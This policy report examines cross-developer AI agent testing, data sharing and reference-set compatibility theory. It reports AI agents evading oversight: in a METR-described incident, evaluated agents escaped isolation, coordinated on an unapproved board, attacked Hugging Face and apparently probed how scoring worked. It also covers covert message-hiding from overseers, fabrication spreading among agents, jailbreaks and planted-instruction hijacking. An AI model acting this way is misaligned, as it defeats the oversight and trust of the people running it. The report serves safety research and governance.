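# Government requirements for testing AI models together, and the barriers to data sharing between developers

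## What it means to test AI models together, and who tests them now

Cross-model interaction testing means running AI models or agents from two or more developers in one environment to see how they behave together. In most safety testing, a tester examines one company's model at a time, asking it dangerous questions or setting it tasks and recording its responses. The difference has begun to matter because businesses, public bodies and individuals now use AI agents on the same websites, markets and networks, where one company's agent encounters another's. In a report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that such encounters can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

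Governments could require or encourage tests of these encounters, or leave the matter to the companies. But a tester must obtain models from two rival firms, and perhaps some of their data, and the firms have reasons not to share either.

### Models, agents and the companies behind them

A model, in this context, is nearly always a large language model: a program that a company trains on very large amounts of text and that produces text in reply to text. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take actions over many steps. Reid and colleagues divide an agent into three parts. There is the model itself; there is a harness, the software that turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back in; and there is a scaffold, further software that supplies particular tools, a memory or outside services. The whole runs in a loop: the agent plans a step, takes it, observes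 the outcome and repeats. On their definition a system without that loop isn't an agent, however clever its answers. (They also caution that words like "plan" and "negotiate" describe a pattern in an agent's behaviour and imply no human-like understanding or intent.)

The developer is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, such as an insurer that runs an agent on OpenAI's model to process claims. One company can be both. The harness and scaffold may come from the developer, the deployer or an open-source project, so two agents built on the same model can behave quite differently. Developers who test their models together, with their own software around each one, may therefore miss some behaviour of the agents that deployers release.

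Older chatbots raised few of these problems because they worked in isolation. According to *Agent Security RFI*, a person had to copy and paste one chatbot's output into another, but one agent's output can become another's input directly, across networks that may span several operators. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) uses the usual term, "multi-agent system", for any system in which two or more AI agents interact.

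The term "multi-agent system" covers more than interaction between different models. Reid and colleagues sort these systems by who governs the agents: one organisation, several organisations under agreed rules, or no central authority, as on the open internet. These categories don't depend on who trained the models. A single insurer may control agents from two developers, and two firms that trade with each other may use the same developer's model. So an official who reads that a test covered "agents from different companies" should ask whether the companies trained the models or only used them.

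### One negotiation, four tests

Suppose a school district wants to buy 500 laptops. It uses a purchasing agent built on Company A's model, which may pay at most $400 per laptop. The supplier uses a sales agent built on Company B's model, which may not accept less than $330. Testers could examine this small market in four ways, which people often confuse.

To test one model alone, a tester would put the buyer's agent in front of a scripted seller, or a person playing one, and check whether the agent stays under its price ceiling, whether it reveals the ceiling, and whether it obeys an instruction hidden in the price list. Planting such an instruction is called agent hijacking, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts it among its main concerns about agents. The tester makes up everything the seller does in such a test.

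In a cross-evaluation, Company A's staff test Company B's model on its own. They might have a scripted buyer press the sales agent to lie about how many laptops are in stock. Company B can then test Company A's model in the same way. The two firms will have cooperated and written two reports, but their models will not have interacted.

A developer can test some interactions using only copies of its own model. Company A might have its model play both buyer and seller, or send 200 buyers' agents to one seller at the same moment to see whether they all hold out for the same discount. But Company A can't learn from these tests how its model responds to a counterpart with different training.

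A's buyer and B's seller bargain with each other only in cross-model interaction testing, which lets the tester look for problems that arise between them. For example, B's style of persuasion might get A to reveal its price ceiling, each agent might wait for the other to confirm so that the talks never end, or the two might agree on delivery terms that neither owner authorised.

The case for a joint test rests on failures that a good script, a cross-evaluation and a test with many copies of one model would all miss. If A's agent reveals its maximum price to anyone who asks, for example, a scripted seller would expose the flaw for much less money and without a rival's help. A government would want some evidence of how many failures only a joint test would find before ordering anyone to look for them.

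### What a tester might ask for, and who would receive it

Testers can run a simple version of the laptop negotiation with two paid accounts, if each company's terms of use allow it. More thorough versions need more from the developers. The table lists what testers might need, roughly from least to most sensitive.

| What the tester gets | What it adds to the laptop test | What the developer risks |
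|---|---|---|
| Public access | The two agents bargain as ordinary customers would run them | Little, since anyone can buy it |
| Unreleased models | Problems come to light before the agents reach the market | Early disclosure of new capabilities and release plans |
| Versions with safeguards off | The tester sees what the agents would do if the usual filters failed | A leak of a model that will assist with misuse |
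| Hidden reasoning, the working text a model produces before its answer and that users may not see | Clues to why the buyer's agent accepted a bad price | Material that could help a rival copy the model's abilities |
| Deployment logs and incident records | Evidence of which agents meet in practice and what has already gone wrong | Customers' private data, embarrassment and lawsuits |
| Weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model | The tester can run, alter and inspect the model without the developer | The model itself |

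The order is a matter of judgement. A one-line incident record may be less sensitive than an unreleased model, and the secrets in a log often belong to a customer, who may have a say in whether they are shared. A joint test doesn't need everything in the table, but a tester with only public access will often have to guess. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, says in the Associated Press' November 2026 news report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that a check of the final result may show a correctly booked flight, while only the entire set of steps would show that the agent made a huge mistake on the way. The steps matter at least as much in a negotiation, where the final result is just a price.

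The risk of sharing data also depends on who receives it. A government body sells no competing model and can promise confidentiality, but it can also act on what it learns. In June 2026, the chief executive of Amazon reportedly told the US Treasury secretary about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, in Anthropic's model Fable 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The administration imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both from the public worldwide. The Commerce Department fully lifted the controls on June 30. After this episode, developers may hesitate to tell the government about known weaknesses in their models.

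A third-party evaluator, an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or inspects its safety practices, has no such powers. It depends on the companies, which can limit its access or stop using it, as the Associated Press notes. Even so, the companies that signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House agreed to hire, by December 31, 2026, an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

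Test data is hardest to share with a rival, which can use it to time its own releases, set its prices or train a competing model. Exchanges between rivals are also the most likely to raise competition law issues. The companies in a joint test can avoid exchanging data directly if a neutral host runs both agents and returns to each developer only its own agent's record. Each developer would still learn a little about the other's agent, since the record of what A's buyer read during the negotiation consists largely of what B's seller wrote.

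### Who tests now

In the United States, the main tester is a small office inside NIST. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, released on May 5, 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government evaluate models before and after public release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that, according to a spokesperson, earlier partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated terms. The office now has arrangements with five competing developers, which is roughly what the host of a joint test would need.

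By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, and NIST says developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. A government body therefore already receives two of the more sensitive items in the table, though no law requires developers to provide them. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings. NIST's announcement did not mention hidden reasoning, deployment logs or weights, or any plan to run one developer's model against another's. It is unclear whether the agreements would permit such testing.

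The office's own condition is another reason for doubt. The administration has renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press reported in November that it had no permanent leader and an allocation of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center still produces guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, including notifying the government, which would also give the government some incident records.

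A separate American arrangement comes from the White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The 30 days are counted back from that early release, which may come well before the public one. The order promises to protect confidentiality and intellectual property, and this section of it cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides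 which models cross it, with no outside check.

Officials finished the detailed framework by its August deadline, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, but did not publish it. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, running a joint test with an allied institute would become much harder. Conner's title also calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, which is understandable because later in June OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted organisations at the White House's request, according to Lau and colleagues. The order's scope matters more here than how binding it is,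 because the order concerns what a single model can do in a cyberattack and does not address how models behave together.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also depends on consent. It receives advanced models from the major developers under voluntary agreements, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. In one 2026 exercise, UK AISI had sensitive access to seven models from several companies. It tested them over 122 runs on two cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour.

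Each agent worked on its challenge separately and the institute compared the results, so this was still not a cross-model interaction test. Other published work can be mistaken for one too. UK AISI describes a joint testing exercise on agents, where "joint" means that institutes from several countries worked together. Singapore's institute led on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led on cybersecurity. The models themselves worked on tasks from public benchmarks. NIST compares models from different developers, reporting that those from the Chinese developer DeepSeek are easier to hijack than leading American ones. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions on which the company Scale AI scored roughly 30 models separately.

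As described, none of these four projects tested how one developer's model interacts with another's. The American government could still have run such a test without the public knowing, because its cyber benchmarking is classified and the Associated Press reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research.

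## How well it is shown that interactions cause failures

Researchers have repeatedly shown in the laboratory that groups of AI agents can fail in ways that their members don't fail alone. They have shown far less about failures that arise because the agents come from different developers. Most of the experiments use copies of one model or several models from one company. The worst incidents outside the laboratory involve either a single developer's agents or older, much simpler software.

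*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveys these risks for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Its more than 40 authors include some at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. They object that developers build and test today's systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. They sort failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

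### Ways to fail together

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to reach it. In the laptop purchase, the school district and the supplier both want the machines to arrive before term starts. If the buyer's agent takes "deadline" to mean the arrival date and the seller's agent takes it to mean the dispatch date, the laptops come late, even though each agent kept to the agreement as it understood it. Reid and colleagues point out that a standard order form doesn't solve this problem, because two organisations can interpret the same field differently.

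Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome between agents with different goals in which at least one side could have done better without the other doing worse, even if neither is hostile. Any price between the supplier's minimum of $330 and the district's maximum of $400 suits both. But neither agent knows the other's limit, so each has a reason to hold out for a better price than it needs, and sometimes both hold out for too much and the sale falls through. Incentives cause this kind of failure, so more capable models won't necessarily avoid it.

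Collusion is cooperation at someone else's expense. If four suppliers' agents each learn that the others match every price cut, they may all stop cutting prices, and the district will pay close to $400 whichever supplier it chooses. This can happen without the agents communicating or their owners asking for it.

Errors and malicious instructions can also pass from one agent to another, whatever the agents' goals. A hidden instruction in the supplier's price list might get into the buyer's summary and from there reach the agent that makes the district's payments. According to Reid and colleagues, language models tend to accept text from another agent as legitimate.

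Many agents may also fail at once, even if they never interact, because they share a weakness. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so a very large number of agents may run on a handful of models and have the same faults. A phrase that tricks one district's agent may trick the agents of every other district that uses the same model.

It may seem odd that a group can fail when every member has passed its own test, but a small proof from the bank Santander's AI laboratory shows how. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, imagine two groups of loan applicants who are equally creditworthy, except that the bank has thinner records on one group. Each component of the lending system calculates a cautious score:

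score = estimated creditworthiness − (λ × uncertainty) + random error

Here λ sets how heavily the component penalises missing information. The component approves anyone whose score reaches a threshold. Its own check tests only whether two applicants with the same score and circumstances get the same decision, and the component always passes. Suppose two applicants both deserve a 70, λ is 1, the threshold is 65, and there is no random error. The applicant with an uncertainty of 2 scores 68 and gets the loan, while the applicant with an uncertainty of 10 scores 60 and doesn't. Over thousands of applicants, the bank may break its limit on the gap in approval rates between groups, even though no component failed its check.

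The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that anyone needs a joint test. A single component would produce the same gap, and a tester who compared its approval rates by group would notice the gap. The example therefore supports checking outcomes more than it supports bringing two developers together. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues don't estimate real effects in banking, and they say that their lending simulation is not a general proof of failures from strategic interaction.

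### Experiments with more than one model

For each experiment, an official should ask whether testing one model alone would have caught the failure, and whether the researchers needed anything an ordinary customer can't get. If outsiders can already find the failures without special access, a government has less reason to order developers to share it.

The AI Village, a public experiment run by a project of the non-profit Sage, comes closest to the situation that worries people. Its agents come from several companies and share a group chat, and each has a computer, an email account and a lasting memory. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from mid-2025, when four agents, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, were organising an event. o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested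 that the list existed, rather than replying that it didn't, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof. The four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Each agent wasted more than eight hours before a person stepped in.

No test of one model would have reproduced that whole chain of events, but simple tests would have revealed the first steps. o3 made things up so often that the Village eventually banned it, and a tester could have asked Sonnet for a file that didn't exist and watched what it did. Only the persistent shared belief required a group, and it isn't clear that the group had to include models from two developers. Four copies of Sonnet might have behaved the same way, but nobody ran that comparison. Although this was only one episode, it does count against the popular remedy of mixing models from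 different companies so that they catch each other's mistakes, because the Village's agents were already a mixture and the mistake spread anyway. The set-up seems to have required only the public versions of the models.

Hammond and colleagues ran a tidier experiment on miscoordination. They fine-tuned two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, training each one further on a narrow set of examples. One version learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned to pull over to the left, as an Indian convention requires. A third model described road scenes to both, and each chose what to do. The fine-tuned pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for ordinary versions of GPT-3.5.

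Each specialised model followed its own rule, so a test of either one alone would have found nothing wrong. This is the strongest example of a failure that only a joint test catches, but it is artificial. The researchers gave the models incompatible rules, and anyone who had read both sets of training examples could have predicted the result. All the models came from OpenAI, which sold both the models and the fine-tuning to ordinary customers.

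Errors that grow as they pass along a chain are easier to find. In another experiment, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, such as a humorous one or one for teenagers, and answered the questions from the latest version. Its share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Testing only one rewrite would have missed most of this drop, but running a single model in a loop was enough to reveal it.

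Planted instructions can spread faster. Gu and colleagues (2024), whose work Hammond and colleagues summarise, simulated networks of up to a million agents and found that a single doctored image could compromise every agent in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at each step, for example, a million agents would take about twenty steps and two million would take one more. But the underlying weakness is that an agent obeys instructions hidden in what it reads, and ordinary hijacking tests of a single agent check for that. Testing the whole network adds an estimate of how far the damage would spread.

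Experiments on conflict have compared different developers' models more often than they have tested them together. In GovSim, a benchmark by Piatti and colleagues (2024), agents share a lake full of fish, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and each gains in the short run by taking more than its share. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models. Even with the most advanced, the resource survived in only 54% of cases, according to Hammond and colleagues. Rivera and colleagues (2024) put agents in charge of eight countries in a simulated crisis, and all five models they tried escalated it, even with peaceful options available.

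Vallinder and Hughes (2024) compared models from three developers. They had populations of agents play a repeated game in which everyone does well if all are generous, and let later generations inherit the strategies that had worked. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. Those built on OpenAI's GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and those built on Google's Gemini frequently fell below 60%. The results came from five runs with different random starting points.

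Each population ran on one developer's model, so Google could have found Gemini's weakness on its own by testing copies of Gemini together. The study doesn't show how a mixed population would behave. The less cooperative agents might make the others less cooperative, or they might become more cooperative themselves. Earlier work by Leibo and colleagues gives some reason for pessimism, since agents that saw others take too much of a shared resource tended to take more themselves. Anyone with paid accounts at the three companies could have tested a mixed population.

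The most striking laboratory result on collusion comes from Motwani and colleagues (2024), who asked one model to hide a message in harmless-looking text so that a second model could read it and an equally capable overseer would not notice. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and Mixtral 8x7B 16%. The much older GPT-2 couldn't do it at all. None of these models had any special training for the task. But the researchers told them to hide the messages, so the results don't show whether agents would do so unasked.

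Success rates also rose when the sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Two copies of one model, or two models from one company, are more likely to share such knowledge than models from rival companies. If this holds in practice, the pairs most able to exchange secret messages are those a developer can test in-house.

The evidence on shared weaknesses comes from the largest sample. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models from public leaderboards, which rank models by their answers to standard questions. Reid and colleagues report that when two of these models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If every question had four options, two models that guessed among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. A particularly tempting wrong answer would also make matches more common, as it would among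 people. Even so, the result is bad news for a company that uses one developer's model to check another's work, because the checker would approve the mistake in about 60% of cases where both models are wrong.

A test of one model can't reveal this overlap, but finding it doesn't require two models to interact. Kim and colleagues compared answers that each model had given separately, and the leaderboards they used were public.

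Agents can also persuade one another to accept wrong answers. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which one persuasive agent with a false answer joined a debate among several others. The group's accuracy dropped by 10 to 40 percentage points. A tester can easily simulate that persuasive agent with a script or a second copy of the model.

The AI Village is the only one of these experiments that clearly put agents from different developers in the same environment to work on the same task. None of the experiments seems to have needed unreleased models, hidden reasoning or a developer's logs. Such access could still be useful, because researchers can only publish the studies they are able to do.

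### What has happened outside the laboratory

The most alarming event of 2026 involved agents from one developer, OpenAI. In July, during an evaluation of their cyber abilities, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and about 700 joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying more to work out how the evaluation was scored than to steal the answers.

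After July it is hard to argue that group behaviour is only a laboratory curiosity. A test of one agent would have included no message board and no other agents to join. But all the agents ran on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could have tested for this behaviour by running many copies, without a rival's help. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from the same model may find it easier to reason about one another. If so, agents from different developers may cooperate less readily, and the incident may overstate the danger from a mixed group. The investigators, though, probably did need more than public access, because a customer's account wouldn't have given METR the messages or reasoning of OpenAI's agents during an internal evaluation.

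The best field evidence of harm between competitors' systems comes from petrol stations. German stations began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017, and Assad and colleagues studied the effect on their margins. Hammond and colleagues, citing a 2020 version of the study, report that margins rose 28% in markets with two competitors. Reid and colleagues report a rise of roughly 36% in markets with two or three. Either way, drivers paid noticeably more, though the programs had no way to communicate. A test of one program against a second copy of itself might have revealed this effect, but a test against a scripted rival with fixed prices probably would not have, because the program has to learn that its rival will follow a price rise.

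Trading algorithms contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, which briefly cut the value of American shares by about $1 trillion. In 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing bots reacted to each other until the price of a biology textbook reached $24 million. None of this software contained a language model. These cases are good evidence that simple programs with different owners can produce a result that no owner intended, but much weaker evidence about how often agents built on language models will do so.

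Attackers have started to target AI agents in public places. Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, including 60 duplicates from one account. These were only attempts, which do no harm if the agents ignore them. Qu and colleagues (2026) hid malicious instructions in the documentation of add-on "skills" for agents and regularly got past the defences of four widely used agent systems. Reid and colleagues report that a public register of software vulnerabilities already contains confirmed incidents of this type. Here too, better testing of each agent would help a lot.

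None of these cases involved one developer's language-model agent causing serious harm by interacting with another developer's agent. The closest is the AI Village, where the loss was four days of work in an experiment.

The shortage of documented failures is only weak reassurance, because few agents have had the opportunity to interact. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found that organisations had plenty of agents but rarely connected them deliberately. Walmart, for example, uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with its suppliers, but the suppliers still use people. Firms are also slow to publicise their failures, and public incident databases record only harms that have become known, so they miss the subtler problems that companies find internally. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) ask for industry-wide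 systems to report incidents and share lessons from them. All four have posts at Google or Google DeepMind, one as a visiting faculty member, and Google would itself have to report under such a system.

### How much one developer could fix alone

One fair objection is that researchers arranged many of these failures. They trained the conflicting driving rules into the models, ordered models to hide messages, and put agents in games without a manager to complain to or a contract to enforce. Hammond and colleagues concede that most research on AI collusion is speculative or confined to simple settings, and they ask for studies of how well simulations match real use.

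Many of the models are also old. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations behind the current ones, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as models get better at communicating. A more capable driver, for example, might ask which way the other driver intends to move. Better communication won't necessarily help with conflict or collusion, which arise from the agents' goals, and Hammond and colleagues warn that greater capability could make those outcomes worse. In the experiment on hidden messages, the stronger GPT models did better than the weaker ones. Three models are too few to show a trend, but the result gives little support to the idea that these failures will disappear as models improve.

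The sceptic's best argument is that developers and deployers can fix many group failures by improving one agent at a time. Barrak examined a chain in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed initial plan was the strongest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Better planning by one agent would therefore prevent many of the chain's failures. In another study that Reid and colleagues cite, roughly a third of the failures in multi-agent systems came from miscoordination, including failures to ask for clarification. Some of these are easy to fix. GitHub's engineers blamed unreliable handoffs between agents on "missing structure, not model capability", and a form with compulsory fields supplies some of that structure. If the delivery date is missing from the laptop order, the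 seller's agent can stop and ask for it.

This argument applies only to weaknesses that developers know about, because they can't fix the others. A company that writes a script to simulate its rival's agent relies on its own assumptions, and the real agent may behave differently. In the driving experiment, for example, a developer that had only seen cars pull over to the right would have written a script in which every other car did the same. No one has measured how often real products from different developers differ in this way.

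The experiments above leave out the most useful comparison, which would run the same task with two agents from Company A, two from Company B, and one from each. If the pairs from A failed in 5 runs out of 100, those from B in 7 and the mixed pairs in 30, mixing the agents would be the cause, and a developer that tested only copies of its own agent would miss the problem. If the mixed pairs failed in 6, tests with copies would be good enough for that task. The driving experiment is close to this design, but Hammond and colleagues compared the mixed pair with untrained models, not with two cars that followed the same rule. For agents already on sale, researchers could start with two paid accounts.

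## Choosing which combinations to test, and running the tests

That comparison requires only three pairings for two models. Twelve models require far more, and every model update makes some results out of date. A government that wants joint tests has to decide which combinations matter enough to test and who will run the tests.

### How many combinations there are

Suppose twelve models are on sale. They can form 66 pairs of different models and 220 groups of three. A tester might write 50 scenarios, such as a laptop purchase or a disputed invoice, and run each one 20 times, because an agent may act differently each time it gets the same task. That comes to 1,000 runs for one pair and 66,000 for all of them. Pairing each model with a copy of itself, for comparison, adds 12,000 runs. Testing the groups of three would take 220,000 runs.

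The number of combinations rises again when agents have roles. Company A's model can be the buyer or the seller, so the 66 pairs become 132 arrangements. *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (2026) used only two models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but gave them three jobs: producing an answer, judging it against ethical guidelines and revising it. Two models in three jobs make eight configurations, six of which mix the developers. Twelve models in the same three jobs would make 1,728. The software around each model adds more combinations. If each of the twelve models ran in five popular harnesses, there would be 60 agents and 1,770 pairs.

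Nobody will test all of that, but 66,000 runs is manageable. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in July the company reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests, more than twice as many, for one developer's models and one kind of risk. At an illustrative $2 per run, testing every pair would cost $132,000, a small part of CAISSI's reported $10 million a year, though a negotiation that lasts for days would cost much more. Access to the models and good scenarios are probably harder to get than computing time.

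A tester can also skip most pairs. If four of the twelve models do nearly all the purchasing, testing the six pairs among them takes only 6,000 runs. Without deployment logs, the tester has to guess from market shares which agents interact most often. Pairs deserve priority when their agents can spend money or change records without a person's approval.

Testing three agents together is worth the expense when a failure can occur only with the third agent present. For example, a supplier with 800 laptops can fill an order for 500 from either of two districts, but not from both. Each district's agent would pass a separate test with the supplier's agent. Only a test with both districts' agents would show whether the supplier's agent promises the same 200 laptops twice.

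### What 1,000 clean runs show

Suppose the agents from A and B get through all 1,000 runs without a failure. Their true failure rate may still be above zero. If it were 0.3%, each run would succeed with a probability of 0.997, and the chance of 1,000 successes in a row would be 0.997 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 5%. Any higher rate would make a clean record less likely still. Statisticians therefore say that the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. (A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean runs.)

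Whether 0.3% is good enough depends on how often the agents meet. In a market with a million negotiations a day, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to 0.03% takes about 10,000 runs without a failure for each pair, or 660,000 for all 66.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which they probably aren't, because the 20 runs of each scenario share the same price list and instructions. If all 20 always gave the same result, the tester would have only 50 independent observations, and the upper bound would be about 6%. The right figure is between 0.3% and 6%, depending on how much the scenario determines the result. For any single scenario, 20 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 14%. A tester with a fixed budget may therefore learn more from 500 scenarios run twice each than from 50 run 20 times each.

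The more pairs are tested, the more likely it is that some will have no failures by luck. If all 66 pairs had a true failure rate of 0.3%, about three would still have no failures in testing, and their developers might advertise that result.

Running a test more times gives no information about scenarios that nobody wrote or failures that the scoring doesn't detect. Reid and colleagues separate an agent's capability to do something from its propensity to do it under the conditions of real use. One example can show that an agent is able to deceive a counterpart, but showing that it isn't would take an exhaustive search, and the agent's owner may have a reason to hide the ability. A joint test mostly measures propensity, so its results hold only as far as the test resembles the market.

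### Testing against a reference set

Over time, retesting after updates takes more runs than the initial tests. When one developer updates its model, 11 of the 66 pairs need testing again, which takes 11,000 runs. If each of the twelve developers updated its model four times a year, retesting would take 528,000 runs a year.

*Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2026) proposes an arrangement that requires fewer test runs. A regulator publishes a reference set of agents, called the "seed", and each developer tests its own agent against that set without having to deal with the other developers. With four reference agents and twelve models, initial testing takes 48,000 runs instead of 66,000, and testing an updated model takes 4,000 instead of 11,000. The initial saving grows with the number of models. Thirty models would need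 120,000 runs instead of 435,000.

Two agents can each work with every member of the reference set and still fail with each other, so approving every agent that passes this test does not ensure that approved agents are safe together. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues show this using points in a plane. Suppose each agent is a point, and two agents are safe together if they are at most 10 metres apart. The regulator publishes one reference point. Company A puts its agent 10 metres east of it, and Company B puts its agent 10 metres west of it. Both agents pass because each is within 10 metres of the reference point, but they are 20 metres apart and so are not safe together.

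A reference test could miss the confusion over "deadline" in the laptop purchase in the same way. If the reference agents always state both the dispatch date and the arrival date, the different readings of the word by the buyer's and seller's agents won't cause a problem until those two agents deal with each other.

The paper's stricter standard requires an agent to be future-proof. A group of agents is compatible if no arrangement of its members, in any number, leads to an unacceptable outcome. An agent is future-proof if adding it to any compatible group that contains the reference set produces another compatible group. Suppose A's and B's agents both meet this standard. Adding A's agent to the reference set produces a compatible group, so B's agent can join that group too. The two agents are therefore safe together although nobody has tested them together, and a future-proof agent from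 C can join them by the same reasoning.

This standard is demanding because, with one reference point, only an agent at exactly that point is future-proof. If a developer puts its agent anywhere else, another developer could put one on the opposite side of the reference point, too far from the first agent.

More reference points make the standard easier to meet. For example, if all the points lie on one line and the only reference point is at 0, every agent between −10 and 10 passes, but only an agent at 0 is future-proof. If the regulator adds a second reference point at 6, an agent has to be within 10 metres of both, so only those between −4 and 10 pass. But any agent between 0 and 6 is now within 10 metres of everything that can pass, and is therefore future-proof. If the regulator puts the second reference point at 10 instead, the agents that pass lie between 0 and 10, and all of them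 are future-proof.

A larger reference set thus excludes more designs and gives the rest a firmer guarantee. A regulator that enlarges the set is choosing a convention, much as a country chooses which side of the road to drive on. If the reference agents all run on the models of two large developers, every other developer has to fit in with how those models behave, and a smaller rival could reasonably complain.

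Testing with the reference set alone also limits what a developer can learn. Two agents may produce identical results in every test with the reference agents and still behave differently with other agents. A test that uses only the reference set must pass both or fail both. If only one is future-proof, a regulator who wants the guarantee to hold must fail both. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues call the future-proof agents that a test rejects its "testing loss", and prove that any given reference set has a minimum loss that no better-designed test can avoid. A regulator can lower this minimum by recording more about each run or by choosing reference agents that provoke more varied behaviour.

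### Braking cars and warehouse robots

Li, Fiaschi and colleagues test the theory on two simulated systems. In one, cars drive in a single lane at the same speed and with equal gaps until the front car suddenly brakes. The cars differ only in how quickly they react and how hard they brake. In an invented example with the same rules, every car travels at 20 metres per second, with 20 metres between cars.

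| Car | Distance covered before braking | Braking distance | Total needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference car | 4 m | 40 m | 44 m |
| Company A's car | 18 m | 36 m | 54 m |
| Company B's car | 18 m | 25 m | 43 m |

A following car can stop safely if it needs no more than the 20-metre gap plus the braking distance of the car in front. A's car needs 54 metres and has 60 when it follows the reference car. The reference car needs 44 metres and has 45 when it follows B's car. The other combinations with the reference car are also safe, as are two of A's cars or two of B's. But A's car crashes when it follows B's, because it needs 54 metres and has only 45, even though both companies have passed the reference test and tested their car with a copy of itself.

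A future-proof car must brake no harder than the hardest-braking reference car. It must also stop within the distance of the slowest-stopping reference car, or soon enough to follow the hardest-braking car that could exist. In this system, a developer can calculate its own car's exact reaction time and braking rate from the gaps measured in the tests, so it can check the car perfectly with any reference set, and the testing loss can be zero.

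Combinations fail more easily in the warehouse, where robots cross a grid to reach their goals. Each robot stops when another enters its "yielding zone", a subset of the eight cells around it. There are 256 possible zones, each giving a different design. Only 38 designs worked with copies of themselves, meaning the robots reached their goals without a collision or a long deadlock. Most of those 38 did not work with each other. For example, a robot that yields only to robots on its left will sometimes collide with one that yields only to robots on its right. The largest group of designs that could share a warehouse had five members.

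This result counts against testing agents only with copies of themselves, which would have led developers to approve all 38 designs. But the example is very simple, because the robots follow one fixed rule and can't tell each other where they are going.

The choice of reference robots greatly affected which designs were future-proof. When the researchers used one robot from the group of five as the reference set, no other design was future-proof. Adding a second robot from that group did not make any other design future-proof, but adding a different robot instead made all five future-proof.

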